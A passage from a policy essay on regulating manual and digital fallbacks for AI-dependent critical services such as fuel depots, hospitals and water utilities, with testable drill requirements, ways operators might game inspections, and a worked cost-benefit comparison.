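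Requiring a fallback could do harm if it pushed operators to keep going when they ought to stop. Tired crews working a pipeline by hand might cause a spill. Vermont's physicists could have used their software to deliver complex radiotherapy plans without the usual checks, but chose not to, even though patients were waiting. A sensible rule would let operators name the tasks they will stop, but would have to count the output of those tasks as zero so that customers and regulators knew what to expect.

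Some tasks cannot be done manually at a useful scale. Britain could not have afforded enough clerks to process its flight plans by hand, and a law requiring a manual fallback would only have produced fallback plans that existed on paper or expensive idle staff. For these tasks, the regulator would do better to require an independent backup system, fast repair and a safe way to turn work away.

Another weakness is that written plans and tests may not cover the service itself. Under the US health-data rule, an operator can have a plan with a reassuring name that doesn't cover serving anyone. A pipeline company can pass a test of its communication plan without moving any fuel. Jim Kendig of the Joint Commission said of downtime procedures that "you have to drill it often", whether the backup is another computer system or paper.

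Digital redundancy may also be a better investment than a manual fallback. A tested second AI provider can take over in minutes at close to full output. DORA takes this approach for finance, where manual work would seldom be fast enough. But a single fault can disrupt both providers, as one at Cloudflare did to ChatGPT and Claude. A second provider covers many short outages, and people or older automation cover the rarer ones that affect both.

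### A rule that an inspector could test

A testable rule would state how much the operator must deliver without the AI, how soon, for how long, and how often it must demonstrate that it can. For example, the fuel depot that now uses AI to take orders and schedule trucks might have to deliver 40% of its normal daily volume within 24 hours of losing the AI, serving hospitals and emergency services first. It would have to be able to continue for 30 days and demonstrate this once a year with the AI switched off.

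The depot would fail because its four remaining clerks can manage only 21% by hand, or 27% after refresher training. Its managers would learn this from a drill instead of an emergency. To reach 40%, the depot would need either two more trained clerks or an ordinary scheduling program that did not rely on the AI.

| Term | Example for the depot | What the inspector checks | How the depot might cheat |
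|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum output | 40% of normal daily volume | Fuel loaded during the drill | Holding the drill on a quiet day |
| Deadline | 24 hours | Time from switch-off to 40% | Preparing paperwork the day before |
| Endurance | 30 days | Rosters, supplies and staff hours | Listing people who have other duties |
| Drill frequency | Yearly, for two days | Results of the drill | Using only the best staff |

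The regulator could prevent some of this by choosing the date itself and announcing it that morning. A 24-hour deadline would also rule out improvisation, since companies that had to invent manual methods usually took two days to a week to deliver anything. Hospitals would need a much shorter deadline, and a smelter could safely have a longer one for its paperwork.

Endurance is the hardest term to test, because nobody will run a service by hand for 30 days for an inspection. But a short drill can show how many people each shift needs. Suppose a control room needs six people on shift around the clock. Twelve people working 12-hour shifts can get through a two-day drill, but over a month they would each work 84 hours a week. At 40 hours a week, the company would need about 25 people, which an inspector can check against the payroll.

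The inspector should also track the backlog, because a drill at 80% of normal output can look successful while undone work piles up every hour. The operator should pass only if the backlog stays steady after the operator turns away the work its plan says it will refuse.

The output target has to suit the service. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, pointed out that energy and transport companies can choose to supply one customer ahead of another, but water systems aren't designed to do that. A water company therefore needs a target for its whole network, such as a minimum pressure, rather than a list of customers to supply first.

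Drills carry risks, and it would be reckless for a hospital to switch off every system at a busy time. It could practise one ward at a time and, less often, test the whole hospital on a quiet night, with the systems ready to be switched back on. Ward drills alone aren't enough because they can miss the shared dependencies the July guide warns about. For example, two wards might both plan to use the same runner or printer.

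The rule should also define what counts as a fallback. A second AI model on a different cloud and network is enough if the aim is to survive one provider's failure. If the aim is to be able to switch off a whole class of AI models, the operator must show that it can reach the minimum without any of them. Small municipal utilities would probably need public money to comply, because few could afford the extra staff.

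### An illustrative cost comparison

The figures in this example are assumptions, apart from the length of the outage. Suppose a hospital group uses AI to schedule operations and route laboratory samples, and that a good manual fallback would cost $600,000 a year in training, drills and extra staff. The yearly value of the fallback is

chance of an outage per year × days it lasts × share of output preserved × value of a day's output

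The example uses a 21-day outage because Riggi said that hospitals' critical systems often take three to four weeks to restore (*Why hospitals should prepare for a month of downtime after cyberattack*, Becker's Hospital Review). It assumes a 5% chance of such an outage each year, a fallback that preserves half the group's output, and a normal day's output worth $2 million to patients, insurers and the hospitals together. The fallback is then worth 0.05 × 21 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $1.05 million a year, which justifies its cost.

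The hospital group might still refuse to buy the fallback. If only 30% of the daily loss falls on the group, the fallback saves it $315,000 a year but costs $600,000. This gap is the economic case for requiring a fallback by law, and it disappears if the operator bears most of the loss.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Low value | Yearly benefit | High value | Yearly benefit | Break-even value |
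|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an outage per year | 5% | 0.5% | $105,000 | 10% | $2.1 million | 2.9% |
| Length | 21 days | 7 days | $350,000 | 42 days | $2.1 million | 12 days |
| Output preserved | 50% | 25% | $525,000 | 75% | $1.58 million | 29% |
| Value of a day's output | $2 million | $1 million | $525,000 | $4 million | $2.1 million | $1.14 million |

Doubling any input doubles the benefit, so the result depends most on the least certain input, the chance of an outage. The low value of 0.5% is realistic for ransomware alone, since attacks affected 163 of more than 5,000 American hospitals in six years, or about 27 a year. At that rate, the full fallback would cost almost six times what it saved. AI failures and legal withdrawals would raise the chance, but nobody knows by how much.

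The answer can differ for each part of the fallback. Suppose $20,000 of the $600,000 pays for lists printed every night and a little practice with paper forms, and that these preserve 20% of output. They would save $420,000 a year at a 5% chance of an outage and $42,000 at 0.5%, so they are worth buying in both cases. The other $580,000 preserves a further 30%, which would save $630,000 at 5% but only $63,000 at 0.5%, so it is worth spending only at the higher chance. A regulator unsure of the odds could reasonably require the lists and practice everywhere, and require extra staff only where it had evidence of a higher risk.

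A second AI provider would further weaken the case for extra staff. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year and preserves 95% of output, but works in only three-quarters of outages because the rest affect both providers. It would save about $1.5 million a year. The full manual fallback would then be needed only in the remaining quarter of outages, and would save about $260,000, less than half its cost. The printed lists would still save $105,000.

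The comparison leaves out deaths, which could justify the full fallback in a hospital even if the lost output did not. It also treats outages as independent. If neighbouring hospitals lost the same AI on the same day, they couldn't take one another's patients, and a day's output at any of them would be worth more than usual. The comparison also omits the benefit of being able to switch off a dangerous system sooner.

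On the starting figures, the full fallback breaks even if a three-week outage happens about once every 35 years. Hospitals and utilities have used today's AI models for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell whether to expect such an outage every 20 years or every 200.
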